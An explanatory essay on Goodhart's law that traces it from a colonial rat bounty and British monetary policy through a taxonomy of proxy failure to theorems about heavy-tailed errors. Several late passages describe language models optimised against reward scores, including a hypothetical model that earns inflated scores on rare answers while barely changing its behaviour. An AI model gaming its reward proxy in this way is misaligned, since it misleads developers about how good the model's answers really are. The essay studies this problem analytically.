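# Goodhart's law as a general principle of optimisation, from evolution to legal loopholes

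## What does Goodhart's law say, and where does it come from?

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people, or some other process, optimise the measure instead of the goal. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who made a remark to that effect about monetary policy in 1975. Most people know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers have since applied it to school tests, hospitals, animal courtship signals and machine learning, though whether one principle covers all of these is disputed.

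*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a rat hunt in colonial Hanoi that shows the pattern clearly. In the spring of 1902, French officials feared an outbreak of bubonic plague and offered rat catchers a reward for every corpse. Deliveries grew exponentially over the next months, but the underground rat population seemed no smaller. The heaps of corpses became a nuisance, so officials began to pay for tails instead and opened the scheme to all residents, at one cent a tail. Residents brought in thousands. Then people noticed tailless rats running about the city; catchers had perhaps released them to breed. Some residents farmed rats for their tails. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the number of rats in Hanoi surged.

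John and colleagues take the story from the historian Michael Vann, who published *Of Rats, Rice, and Race* in 2003. Vann and Clarke later retold it as a graphic history with a section of primary sources from the colony. The last episode, the release of the rats, is the least well supported, since John and colleagues give no separate reference for it.

A more famous version has much weaker evidence behind it. British authorities in India (usually in Delhi) offer a reward for dead cobras, people breed cobras to collect it, and the country ends up with more snakes than before. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, repeat the story but call it "supposed". John and colleagues' only source for it is a 2001 book by the economist Horst Siebert, written half a century after British rule ended. The term "cobra effect" is therefore safer as the name of an idea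 than as a reference to a historical event.

The goal is what someone wants, which in Hanoi was fewer rats. For a system without intentions, such as a species, the goal is the outcome that its behaviour appears to serve. A proxy is an observable quantity, signal or rule that stands in for the goal. In Hanoi it was first the number of corpses, then the number of tails. An optimiser is any process that pushes the proxy up, in this case the residents seeking the bounty. Optimisation pressure is how hard or how long the optimiser pushes, and officials increased it when they let everyone take part. Gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal, as the tail farmers did. John and colleagues call the resulting divergence of proxy from goal "proxy failure", by analogy with "market failure", and they include both partial and complete divergence.

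### The monetary case

Goodhart's own example is harder to interpret than the rats. In the early 1970s many central banks wanted a quantity they could steer in order to control inflation. The Bank of England, where Goodhart was an adviser, used M3 for this purpose, a broad count of the money stock that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. Low inflation was the goal and M3 growth was the proxy. Officials wanted to restrain the proxy rather than raise it, but the argument applies in either case.

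A statistical relation called the demand for money joined the two. Hacche, in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a Bank research paper of 1974, started from this form:

ln M* = a₀ + a₁ ln Y + a₂ ln P + a₃ ln r

Here M* is the stock of money that households and firms want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is an interest rate. Each quarter, actual holdings move a fixed fraction of the way towards M*. If the coefficients stay constant, a central bank that knows them can work out which interest rate will produce the money growth it wants, and can treat fast money growth as a sign of fast growth in spending. The coefficients had seemed stable. In 1972 another Bank economist, L. D. D. Price, judged that equations of this kind explained the past well enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

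By then the institutions underlying the equations had already changed. Through the 1960s the authorities had restrained bank lending mainly with ceilings, and the big clearing banks had fixed their interest rates by cartel. In September 1971 a reform called Competition and Credit Control abolished both. The Bank now planned to manage credit through interest rates and market operations. The historian Duncan Needham showed in *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73* that the Bank and the Treasury were also following unpublished objectives for the money supply from that year.

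The equations then failed. Hacche fitted them to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and compared their forecasts with the ten quarters that followed. The M3 equation forecast too little growth in nine of the ten, and in eight of those it was off by more than twice its standard error. For companies' holdings alone, the error in the third quarter of 1973 was over 11 per cent. *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s* (Needham, 2011) quotes a senior Bank official who had conceded in public by April 1973 that the old relationships no longer held. According to Needham (2014), broad money had grown by 72 per cent by the time the authorities in effect abandoned the policy in December 1973.

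In *Competition and Credit Control*, Goodhart (2014) later explained how this happened. The cartel had kept a constant gap between the rate at which banks lent and the rate they paid on deposits. Because the gap had never moved, the data could not show what would happen if it did. After the reform, the banks competed for market share by raising deposit rates and keeping lending rates low, which narrowed the gap. A company with money on deposit and an unused overdraft can pay a bill from either. The narrower the gap, the cheaper it is to draw on the overdraft and leave the deposit alone, which increases both bank lending and M3. At times the gap turned negative, and a company could then borrow from one bank, deposit the money in another and keep the difference, which people in the trade called the merry-go-round. One of the Bank's main tools of restraint, the call for "special deposits" from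 the banks, narrowed the gap further and made things worse.

Goodhart still holds that much of the extra M3 was artificial and meant little for the real economy, so M3 was no longer a good proxy for what it was supposed to indicate. His remedy at the end of 1973, the "corset", penalised banks for bidding for more interest-bearing funds.

It is unclear whether pressure "for control purposes" broke the relation. Unlike the people who farmed tails, the companies on the merry-go-round had no stake in M3 and were not trying to mislead anyone about it. The government had also begun to steer by the money supply at the same time as it deregulated the banks, and Hacche put most weight on the deregulation. The narrower aggregate M1, which Goodhart had urged the Bank to watch instead, deviated significantly in only two of the ten quarters. That fits the idea that the relation breaks for whichever aggregate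 is chosen, but deregulation explains it equally well, since competition for interest-bearing deposits affects M3 far more directly than M1. Taylor, in *Financial Innovation, Inflation and the Stability of the Demand for Broad Money*, found no instability from the 1971 reform in data for 1964 to 1985 once he included the interest rate on new high-interest chequing accounts. On his estimate, the relation only appeared to have collapsed because earlier equations had left out that rate.

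Comparisons across countries provide better support. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, Goodhart recalls that each country tended to target whichever aggregate had so far shown the most stable relation to incomes, and that by 1975 the breakdown seemed most extreme in those aggregates. Some decline was to be expected, because the aggregate with the best past record probably owed part of that record to luck. But losing that luck should have left its relation to incomes about as stable as average, and Goodhart saw it become the least stable. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports supporting evidence from Andersen (1985), who found that the targeted aggregate behaved differently from the rest in each country he examined.

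### What Goodhart wrote, and what others made of it

Goodhart stated the law in a paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. The conference volume appeared in 1976, and the bank's *Select Bibliography of Published Research* lists the paper as the first to refer to the law. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". He attached his own name to the law as a joke. In the encyclopedia entry he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

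The sentence concerns a relation between two quantities, such as money and income. It contains nothing about rating people's performance or about cheating. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives an everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June, and perhaps births a year or so later. A government that wants fewer births might restrict the sale of rings. Couples would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the correlation, though it had been real, would no longer be useful.

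The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in a 1997 article on audit in British universities and credited the idea to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* notes that she was discussing examinations, where good results become less useful for distinguishing between candidates as they come to be expected. Her version replaces Goodhart's regularity with a measure and his policy control with a target, so it can also be applied to schools, hospitals and firms. It also drops "tend to", which makes it too strong if taken literally, because many targets remain rough guides to what they measure. John and colleagues quote Strathern's sentence but defend the milder claim that using an imperfect proxy creates pressure for it to diverge, which it does only if nothing in the system counterbalances that pressure.

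The American economist Robert Lucas published a closely related argument in 1976. People take current policy into account when they make decisions, so a statistical relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Steele finds this less pessimistic than Goodhart's law because Lucas offered a solution, which was to base the model on features of behaviour that a policy change would not affect and to include people's likely reactions. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and goes a little beyond it. Authorities who have announced a target want to be seen to meet it, so they may also change their own conduct, or do nothing when they notice that those they regulate are manipulating the figures.

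Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, came to the problem through evaluating social programmes. In what is now called Campbell's law, he argued that the more decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more corruption pressure it comes under and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about social processes goes beyond both Goodhart and Strathern. A school that drills pupils for a test spoils the test as a measure and, in Campbell's view, probably spoils some of the teaching too.

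Jerome Ravetz described a related problem in *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems* (1971). When a task has subtle or complex goals, skilled people can serve their own ends at the expense of the task, though he did not state this as a law. Steven Kerr's 1975 article criticises the folly of managers who reward one thing while hoping for another. These managers often reward the wrong thing from the outset, so his cases don't depend on a good measure becoming a bad one.

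Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell came before Goodhart, since versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim and Garrabrant agree that Campbell "arguably" has precedence, and Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, describes the two discoveries as independent. Judging by the dates, Campbell has the better claim to the general idea, although the law is named after Goodhart, who stated the monetary version. The sociologist Robert Merton described a similar problem before either of them, in 1940, when he wrote about bureaucrats for whom a rule becomes an end in itself. John and colleagues place his account in the same family as the two laws.

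### Less informative, useless or harmful

People who cite Goodhart's law may mean any of three things. The mildest is that the proxy becomes less informative about the goal among the cases that the optimiser produces. A stronger claim is that further optimisation raises the proxy but has no effect on the goal. The strongest is that further optimisation raises the proxy and makes the goal worse.

Evidence for the mild claim does not establish the others. Suppose an employer hires the top scorers on a test that reflects partly ability and partly luck. Their scores overstate their ability, and the ranking among the best few may be mostly luck, yet the employer still gets abler staff than by hiring at random. Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's both describe a loss of information, while Campbell claims there is damage too. Manheim and Garrabrant shift between the readings. They open with optimisation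 that has become "ineffective or harmful" but then define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of a statistical relationship.

Hanoi went through all three. Once people farmed rats, officials could no longer take a tail as evidence that the city had one rat fewer. Deliveries soared, but the extra effort did not seem to reduce the rat population. If the account of the release is right, the scheme left the city worse off, although the harm came when officials stopped paying for tails, not when they pushed for more.

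Whether optimisation has done harm depends on the baseline. An optimiser may push past the best point and lose some of what it had gained, but still leave the goal better served than if nobody had optimised at all. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. A great deal of this training can do less good than a moderate amount without necessarily being worse than none. Saying that a target "backfired" is a stronger claim, because it means the result was worse than it would have been without the target.

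The residents of Hanoi exploited the proxy knowingly, but proxy failure does not require intent. John and colleagues point out that a proxy can govern outcomes through incentives or through selection. An incentive leads someone to change their behaviour to earn a reward, whereas selection keeps the candidates that score high on the proxy and discards the rest, so no candidate has to change. Manheim and Garrabrant model the simplest case with a threshold c, where a candidate s stays in the pool only if its measured value M(s) is at least c. A peahen that prefers a showy mate selects in this sense, and the peacock does not grow his tail deliberately. The peahen doesn't need any notion of healthy offspring either; biologists ascribe that goal to her because it explains her behaviour. Only one of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish requires a second party with goals of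 its own.

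## How does optimising a proxy pull it away from the goal?

Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Garrabrant introduced them in an earlier blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates all four with height and basketball. Height helps a basketball player, so a scout who knows nothing else about the candidates can reasonably use it as a proxy for ability.

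### Regressional: selecting for luck

The scout who picks the tallest candidate will probably get someone better than average but not the best player available, because ability also depends on things other than height. In general, if the proxy M equals the goal G plus some error E,

M = G + E

then anyone who selects for a high M selects partly for a high G and partly for a high E.

Suppose 1,000 applicants take the employer's test, and each score is the sum of ability and luck. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula for the expected largest of n standard normal draws, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴. For n = 1,000, this gives 3.24 as the expected ability of the most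 able applicant. Scores vary more than ability, with a standard deviation of √2, so the expected top score is √2 × 3.24, or about 4.58.

How much of that 4.58 is ability? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the answer for normal variables. When both averages are zero, it reduces to

expected G, given M = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))

On average, ability and error contribute to the top score in proportion to their variances. Here the variances are equal, so the top scorer's expected ability is about 2.29, half the score. That is far better than the zero expected from hiring at random, and about 71 per cent of what a perfect test would deliver. But an employer who takes the score at face value will expect twice as much ability as the company gets on average.

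| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected goal value of the top scorer | Expected goal value of the truly best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

A wider search makes the overstatement larger, but the employer still gains from searching more widely. Gao and colleagues point out that if normally distributed error is the only problem, the goal must keep rising with the proxy. In their experiments, which optimised a language model's answers against an automatic score, the goal rose and then fell, so such error was not the only problem. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites earlier theorems showing that the guarantee also depends on how common very large errors are.

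It is debatable whether the regressional case counts as Goodhart's law. Across all 1,000 applicants, score and ability correlate at 0.71. Among the top-scoring 1 per cent, the correlation is only about 0.30, because their scores lie close together while their abilities still vary for reasons the test doesn't capture. In that sense the proxy has become a worse guide. But each extra point of score still predicts an extra half point of ability, at the top as everywhere else, so the underlying relation has not collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant call this case the most fundamental of the four, because it affects every inexact measure. *Goodhart Taxonomy* describes it as both the most benign and the hardest to avoid.

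The top scorer also becomes less likely to be the best candidate as the pool grows. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an even chance that the top scorer is also the best candidate requires a correlation between score and quality of about 0.70 with six candidates and about 0.92 with 193. Even if the correlation is 0.95, the top scorer in a large enough pool will usually not be the best candidate, so such a mismatch doesn't mean that the measure is worthless.

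Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. If three projects are all worth exactly nothing and each is estimated with a standard normal error, the highest estimate will average 0.85, and whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by that amount. Their remedy is to shrink the estimates towards what one would have expected beforehand. Companies that run many online experiments face the same problem when they launch the changes that appeared to work best. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a correction of this type reduced the bias more than existing methods in simulations and in evaluations at Meta. Shrinkage mainly corrects the forecast and may leave the choice unchanged, since the same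 applicant still comes first if the employer halves all 1,000 scores.

### Extremal: leaving the range where the relation held

Extremal failure occurs when selection reaches values of the proxy at which its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres) because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A scout who extrapolated from ordinary basketball players would have expected him to be the best of all.

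Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the relation itself is the same everywhere, but people have learned too simple a version of it. Suppose the true relation is

G = M − 0.05M²

For M between 0 and 1, the squared term subtracts at most 5 per cent, which someone fitting a straight line to noisy data will hardly notice. But the goal peaks at M = 10, falls back to zero at M = 20, and is negative beyond that.

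In the other, the relation changes at some boundary a:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

Even a perfect understanding of the observed range would not help here. One example is an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds what it was built for, so the same reading then corresponds to more damage.

A limit on what is possible can also override the correlation between proxy and goal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of two positively correlated normal variables, the proxy and the goal, with every point outside a large circle around the average removed. Someone who draws a few points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value will usually get a good goal value too. With a huge number of draws, the winner lies at the edge of the circle where the proxy is highest, and its goal value falls back to average even though nobody has interfered with anything.

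HDL cholesterol, often called "good" cholesterol, may be a real case from medicine. People with low levels have more heart disease, so a high level looks reassuring. *Sex-Specific Relationships between HDL-Cholesterol Levels and 10-Year Mortality* covers 1.7 million Koreans with cardiovascular disease. Men with HDL below 40 mg/dL had an 18 per cent higher death rate over ten years than men between 40 and 90, after adjustment for age, smoking, alcohol and other factors. Men above 90 had a 36 per cent higher rate. For women above 90, the excess was about 10 per cent. A meta-analysis, *Association between extremely high-density lipoprotein cholesterol and adverse cardiovascular outcomes*, puts the excess risk of death at extremely high levels at 15 per cent, although results vary considerably between its studies and the result for women alone could be due to chance.

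These studies are observational, so some unrecognised condition may both raise HDL and shorten lives. It would still be an extremal failure, because an insurer who picked the customers with the highest HDL would choose badly whether the HDL or the condition was the cause.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Past data indicate how large the errors tend to be within the observed range but may not reveal errors outside it, so extremal failure is harder to anticipate. It can also do more damage, because the goal may fall as the proxy keeps rising.

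### Causal: moving the proxy without the goal

If HDL itself protects the heart, raising it with a drug should reduce cardiovascular events. Niacin raised HDL in two large trials without lowering the risk of these events, as *HDL in Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports. One of the trials was a weak test because the placebo group also took some niacin, and its HDL rose by 13 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the treated group, according to *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*. Another drug, torcetrapib, raised HDL, but cardiovascular events increased by 25 per cent. *Atherosclerosis Residual Lipid Risk* attributes this to suspected side effects, including higher blood pressure, and adds that genetic studies have also cast doubt on the idea that raising HDL lowers risk. The best result came from anacetrapib, which roughly doubled HDL and cut events by about 9 per cent. But it also lowered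 LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 18 per cent, as *Unravelling HDL* notes, so the rise in HDL may not have contributed to the benefit.

Causal failure occurs when someone acts on the system to raise the proxy and the action does not carry over to the goal, or changes how the two are related. Manheim and Garrabrant draw three versions:

- Shared cause: Goal ← X → Proxy. The regulator, their name for whoever is steering by the proxy, sets X.
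- Intermediary: Goal → X → Proxy. The regulator sets X.
- Manipulation: the regulator sets the proxy itself.

A fever illustrates the last two. An infection raises the patient's temperature, which raises the thermometer reading. A drug that only lowers the temperature acts on the intermediary, so the reading improves but the infection remains. Cooling the thermometer under a tap is manipulation. When the proxy and the goal share a cause, acting on that cause may also benefit the goal. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills can improve results on two different tests, but the scores will then probably correlate less, so each becomes a poorer guide to the other.

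Optimising a proxy can pull it away from the goal even when the optimiser understood the initial situation correctly. For example, someone may use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a windy area, then build so many windmills there that they slow the wind.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* identifies causal failure by the fact that it disappears when one only selects and does not intervene. Selecting keen basketball players will yield people who are taller than average, but taking up basketball will not make a person grow taller. Extra effort always brings some gain in the regressional case, but in the causal case it may bring none, and any wasted resources or harmful side effects then leave the goal worse off.

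Extremal and causal failure can look alike. Gao and colleagues use the length of a language model's answers as an example. If answers get longer but no better, it may be that longer answers are better only up to a point and the optimiser has passed it, which is extremal failure. Or informative answers may just happen to be long, so padding a poor answer adds length without information, which is causal failure.

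### Adversarial: an agent who knows the measure

Selecting on a proxy is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure requires an intervention, which the regulator can make alone. Only adversarial failure requires another agent, whose response to the proxy breaks its relationship to the goal.

An agent can introduce errors into a proxy deliberately. In the hiring example, suppose ten of the 1,000 applicants, no better or worse than the rest on average, buy the answers and add five points to their scores. The top scorer will now almost certainly be one of those ten, so the employer is in effect choosing from ten people, and the expected ability of the person hired falls from 2.3 to about 1.1. Cheating by 1% of applicants therefore roughly halves the benefit of the test, and the loss is greater if mainly weak applicants cheat. Checking the average score would reveal almost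 nothing, because it rises by only 0.05. *Goodhart Taxonomy* observes that an adversary can tamper with a few extreme cases more easily than with all cases.

Incentives create such agents. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as the old one plus the regulator's measure:

new goal = old goal + M

The agent then looks for anything that raises M, including causes, such as rat farming in Hanoi, that the regulator had ignored because they never used to vary. An agent who is paid for M alone will put all their effort into the easiest way of raising it, and if that is breeding rats rather than hunting them, that effort does nothing for the goal. This can happen even if the agent means the regulator no harm.

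An agent can also exploit a measure without changing any score. In a model that Manheim and Garrabrant name after Campbell's law, the regulator selects on M = G + X, where G is its goal and X is an error that averages zero. The agent knows this and selects first, on its own goal multiplied by X. For example, a recruitment agency might earn higher fees on some candidates than on others, while the employer's interviews reward polish as well as ability. The agency shortlists polished candidates with high fees and awkward candidates with low fees. The employer then picks from the list by interview, favours the polished candidates, and so ends up with the high-fee ones, even though every interview score was honest.

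The adversarial category fits awkwardly with the other three because it is defined by who acts, while they are defined by what happens to the relation between proxy and goal. An adversary works by bringing about one of those three failures. Rat farming, for example, is both adversarial and a causal manipulation of the proxy. Goodhart's own case is even harder to classify. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats adversarial pressure as the main mechanism behind his original law, but the companies that inflated M3 had no stake in it. They were responding to the Bank's own reform, so the case looks more like causal failure. Manheim and Garrabrant concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart, Campbell and others originally discussed.

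### The comparison with overfitting

Overfitting, a well-studied problem in machine learning, resembles proxy failure. The goal is for a model to do well on new cases, and the proxy is its score on the examples it was trained on. The training procedure is the optimiser, and longer training means more pressure. At first both the score and performance on new cases improve. Later the score keeps improving while performance on new cases stalls and may then get worse. Gao and colleagues describe overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

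Developers detect the problem with test data, examples they have kept out of training. The test score is also a proxy, but its errors are independent of those in the training score, so it gives a fair estimate of the goal as long as nobody optimises the test score itself. Developers who try 1,000 models and keep the one with the best test score have the same problem as the employer with 1,000 applicants, and they need a third set of data to learn how good that model is.

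Choosing among finished models in this way is regressional, since some score well by luck on the examples used. Training a flexible model can cause a worse failure. A curve with ten adjustable parameters can pass exactly through ten noisy points but swing wildly between them, so it predicts worse there than a simpler curve that misses most of the points. *Goodhart Taxonomy* classifies many such failures as extremal.

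The comparison is less helpful outside machine learning. Training and test examples usually come from the same source, so the proxy differs from the goal only because of which examples happened to be drawn, and more data shrinks the difference. In Hanoi, by contrast, counting more tails would not have made tails a better measure of the rat population. Remedies such as stopping training early also rely on testing the model on held-out examples, and a government that could measure its goal that directly would need a proxy less.

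Greater capacity also affects overfitting and the Hanoi rat bounty differently. A model with far more parameters than examples can often fit every training point and still behave smoothly between them, so beyond a certain size, larger models may overfit less. There is no reason to expect that rat farmers with more money and better cages would game the bounty less. The residents of Hanoi changed what they brought in as soon as they learned what officials would pay for, whereas training examples do not change in response to the model.

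## When must optimising a proxy damage the goal?

The four mechanisms explain how a proxy can diverge from its goal, but not when it must. Several recent papers try to answer that with theorems. If the proxy equals the goal plus some error, whether optimisation must damage the goal depends mainly on how common very large errors are and whether they are related to the goal. If the proxy leaves out something that matters, it depends on what the optimiser can take away from the omitted part.

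### Rare but very large errors

Suppose the items in a large pool have goal values that follow a standard normal distribution. Each item's score equals its goal value, except that a fault adds 100 points to the score of one item in every 1,000, at random. Someone who checks 100 items will find no discrepancy nine times out of ten.

A buyer who keeps the top 5 per cent by score does well, getting items that average about 2.0 on the goal. One in fifty of them is there because of the fault, and these average 0, while the others average 2.07. A buyer who keeps only the top 0.1 per cent gets nothing but faulty items, because no other item scores anywhere near 100. The fault struck at random, so these items average 0 on the goal, the same as a random selection would.

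| Share kept, by score | Average goal value with the fault | Average goal value with a normal error of the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.74 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 2.03 | 0.62 |
| 1% | 2.43 | 0.80 |
| 0.2% | 1.68 | 0.96 |
| 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.02 |

The last column replaces the fault with a normally distributed error of equal variance. Both scores have a correlation of 0.30 with the goal across the pool, but the score with the fault is a much better guide for a buyer who selects mildly and a much worse one for a buyer who selects severely. The correlation alone is therefore not enough to predict how well a proxy will work as selection becomes more severe.

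If a buyer selects even harder, the average goal value recovers. Every faulty item received the same 100 points, so the score still ranks the faulty items by goal value, and the top 0.01 per cent average about 1.75. The failure lasts only if there are always larger and rarer errors to find.

That is roughly what it means for errors to be heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the standard definition, in which the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows:

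e^(tx) × P(E > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

For example, under a power law with P(E > x) proportional to 1/x³, doubling x divides the probability by eight, however large x is. Under a standard normal distribution, doubling x from 5 to 10 divides it by more than 10¹⁶.

### When error and goal are unrelated

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same equation as the hiring example, M = G + E, and mostly assume that the error E is independent of the goal G. They model optimisation as keeping only the top fraction α of items by proxy value. They work out how the average goal value of the kept items, and the correlation between proxy and goal among them, change as α shrinks towards zero.

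| Goal | Error | Average goal value as selection tightens |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the average of the whole pool |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the goal's | Keeps rising |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail than the goal's | Eventually falls back to the average of the whole pool |

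The exponential distribution lies on the border between light and heavy tails. Suppose the error follows this distribution and averages 0.1. Once the threshold exceeds 1, every item needs some error to pass, but items with higher goal values need less, so they are more likely to pass. Their relative advantage is the same at every threshold above 1, so raising the threshold further doesn't change the mix of items that pass. The average goal value of those items stays at about 0.90 out of a possible 1.

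When the error follows a power law, the advantage of a good item shrinks as the threshold rises. If the error's tail falls as 1/x³ and the threshold is 100, an item with a goal value of 0 needs an error of at least 100 to pass, and an item with a goal value of 2 needs at least 98. The better item is only about 6 per cent more likely to pass. With a standard normal error, it would be about 10⁸⁶ times as likely to pass. As the power-law threshold rises further, the better item's advantage approaches zero, and the items that pass approach a random sample of the pool.

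Among the items that pass, the correlation between score and goal value can even turn negative. When an error that follows this power law exceeds x, it does so by x/2 on average. With a threshold of 10, items with a goal value of 0 need an error above 10 to pass, and those that pass overshoot by 5 on average. Items with a goal value of 1 need an error above only 9 and overshoot by 4.5 on average, so the worse items that pass have higher scores on average.

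Kwa and colleagues prove more general versions of both outcomes. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above), independent of the goal, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, then

average of G, given M ≥ t → average of G in the whole pool

as the threshold t rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value instead grows without limit. The theorem about heavy tails also bears on a puzzle in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results. For a uniform goal and a log-normal error, their calculations showed the goal rising, falling and then rising again, which they could not prove and report with caveats. Log-normal errors meet the conditions of the theorem, so any second rise cannot last.

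These papers use similar words for different outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when the correlation among the top scorers is close to zero and strong when it is negative. They also have an "infinite" version, in which the average goal value falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* looks instead at where the goal ends up:

- No Goodhart effect: the proxy stays positively correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
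- Benign: the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- Weak: the average goal value stays below some level short of the maximum.
- Strong: the average goal value approaches its minimum.

Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic when the proxy rises without limit but the goal ends up no better than without optimisation. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the outcome is weak by the 2024 definition and benign by the 2025 one. If the goal is uniformly distributed and the error follows a power law, the outcome is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by the 2025 one, and Kwa and colleagues would call it catastrophic.

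The definitions based on the goal are more useful to anyone deciding whether to keep optimising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe "weak" as the case where over-optimising is useless, but the hiring example showed that a correlation near zero does not imply this. "Catastrophic" can also overstate the harm, since the goal ends at its ordinary average and not below it. The optimiser has lost all its earlier gains and the resources it used in the search.

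How much selection does it take for the damage to begin? For a bounded goal with a power-law error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule: it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across the whole pool. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is already about half the pool. At 0.99, it is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule does not carry over to other distributions, however. In one of their examples where the goal also follows a power law, a strong effect appeared only at a selection of about one item in four million.

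Kwa and colleagues ran simulations in which they drew up to 65,536 items and kept the one with the highest proxy score. The goal usually varied twice as much as the error, so the proxy was good in ordinary conditions. With normal errors, the winner's goal value kept rising as they drew more items. In five of the six combinations they tried with heavy-tailed errors of finite variance, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 items and then declined. In the sixth, it peaked much later. With errors of infinite variance, selection never helped noticeably. The damage therefore doesn't always require an astronomical amount of selection.

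Training, like selection, is a form of optimisation. Developers who train a language model to earn a high score often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. They measure this change by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Staying close to the original behaviour doesn't guarantee that a higher score reflects better answers. For example, a model might behave as before except that, one time in a million, it gives an answer whose score is a billion points too high. Its average score would rise by 1,000, while its behaviour would hardly change.

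Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, some model can reach any given average score while staying within any given limit on divergence from the original. If the goal is light-tailed, its average under such models cannot end up above the original model's as the divergence shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find these models, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to move away from the original model and possibly improve the goal as well. When the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty on divergence lets the goal grow without limit.

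### When the error depends on the goal

The favourable results for light tails assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this seems to be false in practice. Jointly normal variables are the easiest case to extend. If a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* shows that for a high threshold m

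average of G, given M > m ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With c = 0, this is the formula from the hiring example. The paper assumes that the goal varies more than the error, so a + c is positive and the goal rises with the proxy. But a + c is also the covariance of the goal with the proxy across the whole pool. So under joint normality, if the proxy is positively correlated with the goal across the pool, the goal keeps rising with the proxy however hard anyone optimises.

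Light tails alone give no such protection. Kwa and colleagues describe an example in which the goal value is standard normal and the proxy's error depends on it. When the goal value lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2; otherwise the error is zero. The proxy is right on average at every value of the goal, and the error is never heavy-tailed. But very large errors are more likely than equally large goal values, so nearly all the top scorers are items with goal values between −1 and 1 and large errors. The average goal value among top scorers therefore stays bounded as their proxy scores grow without limit.

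El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. Goal values in their example run from zero downwards, and the lower an item's goal value, the heavier the tail of its error. The error has the same variance and a mean of zero at every goal value, so comparing means and variances would not reveal the problem. As selection tightens, the selected items increasingly come from the worst ones, because their errors have the heaviest tails, and the average goal value of the selected items falls without limit.

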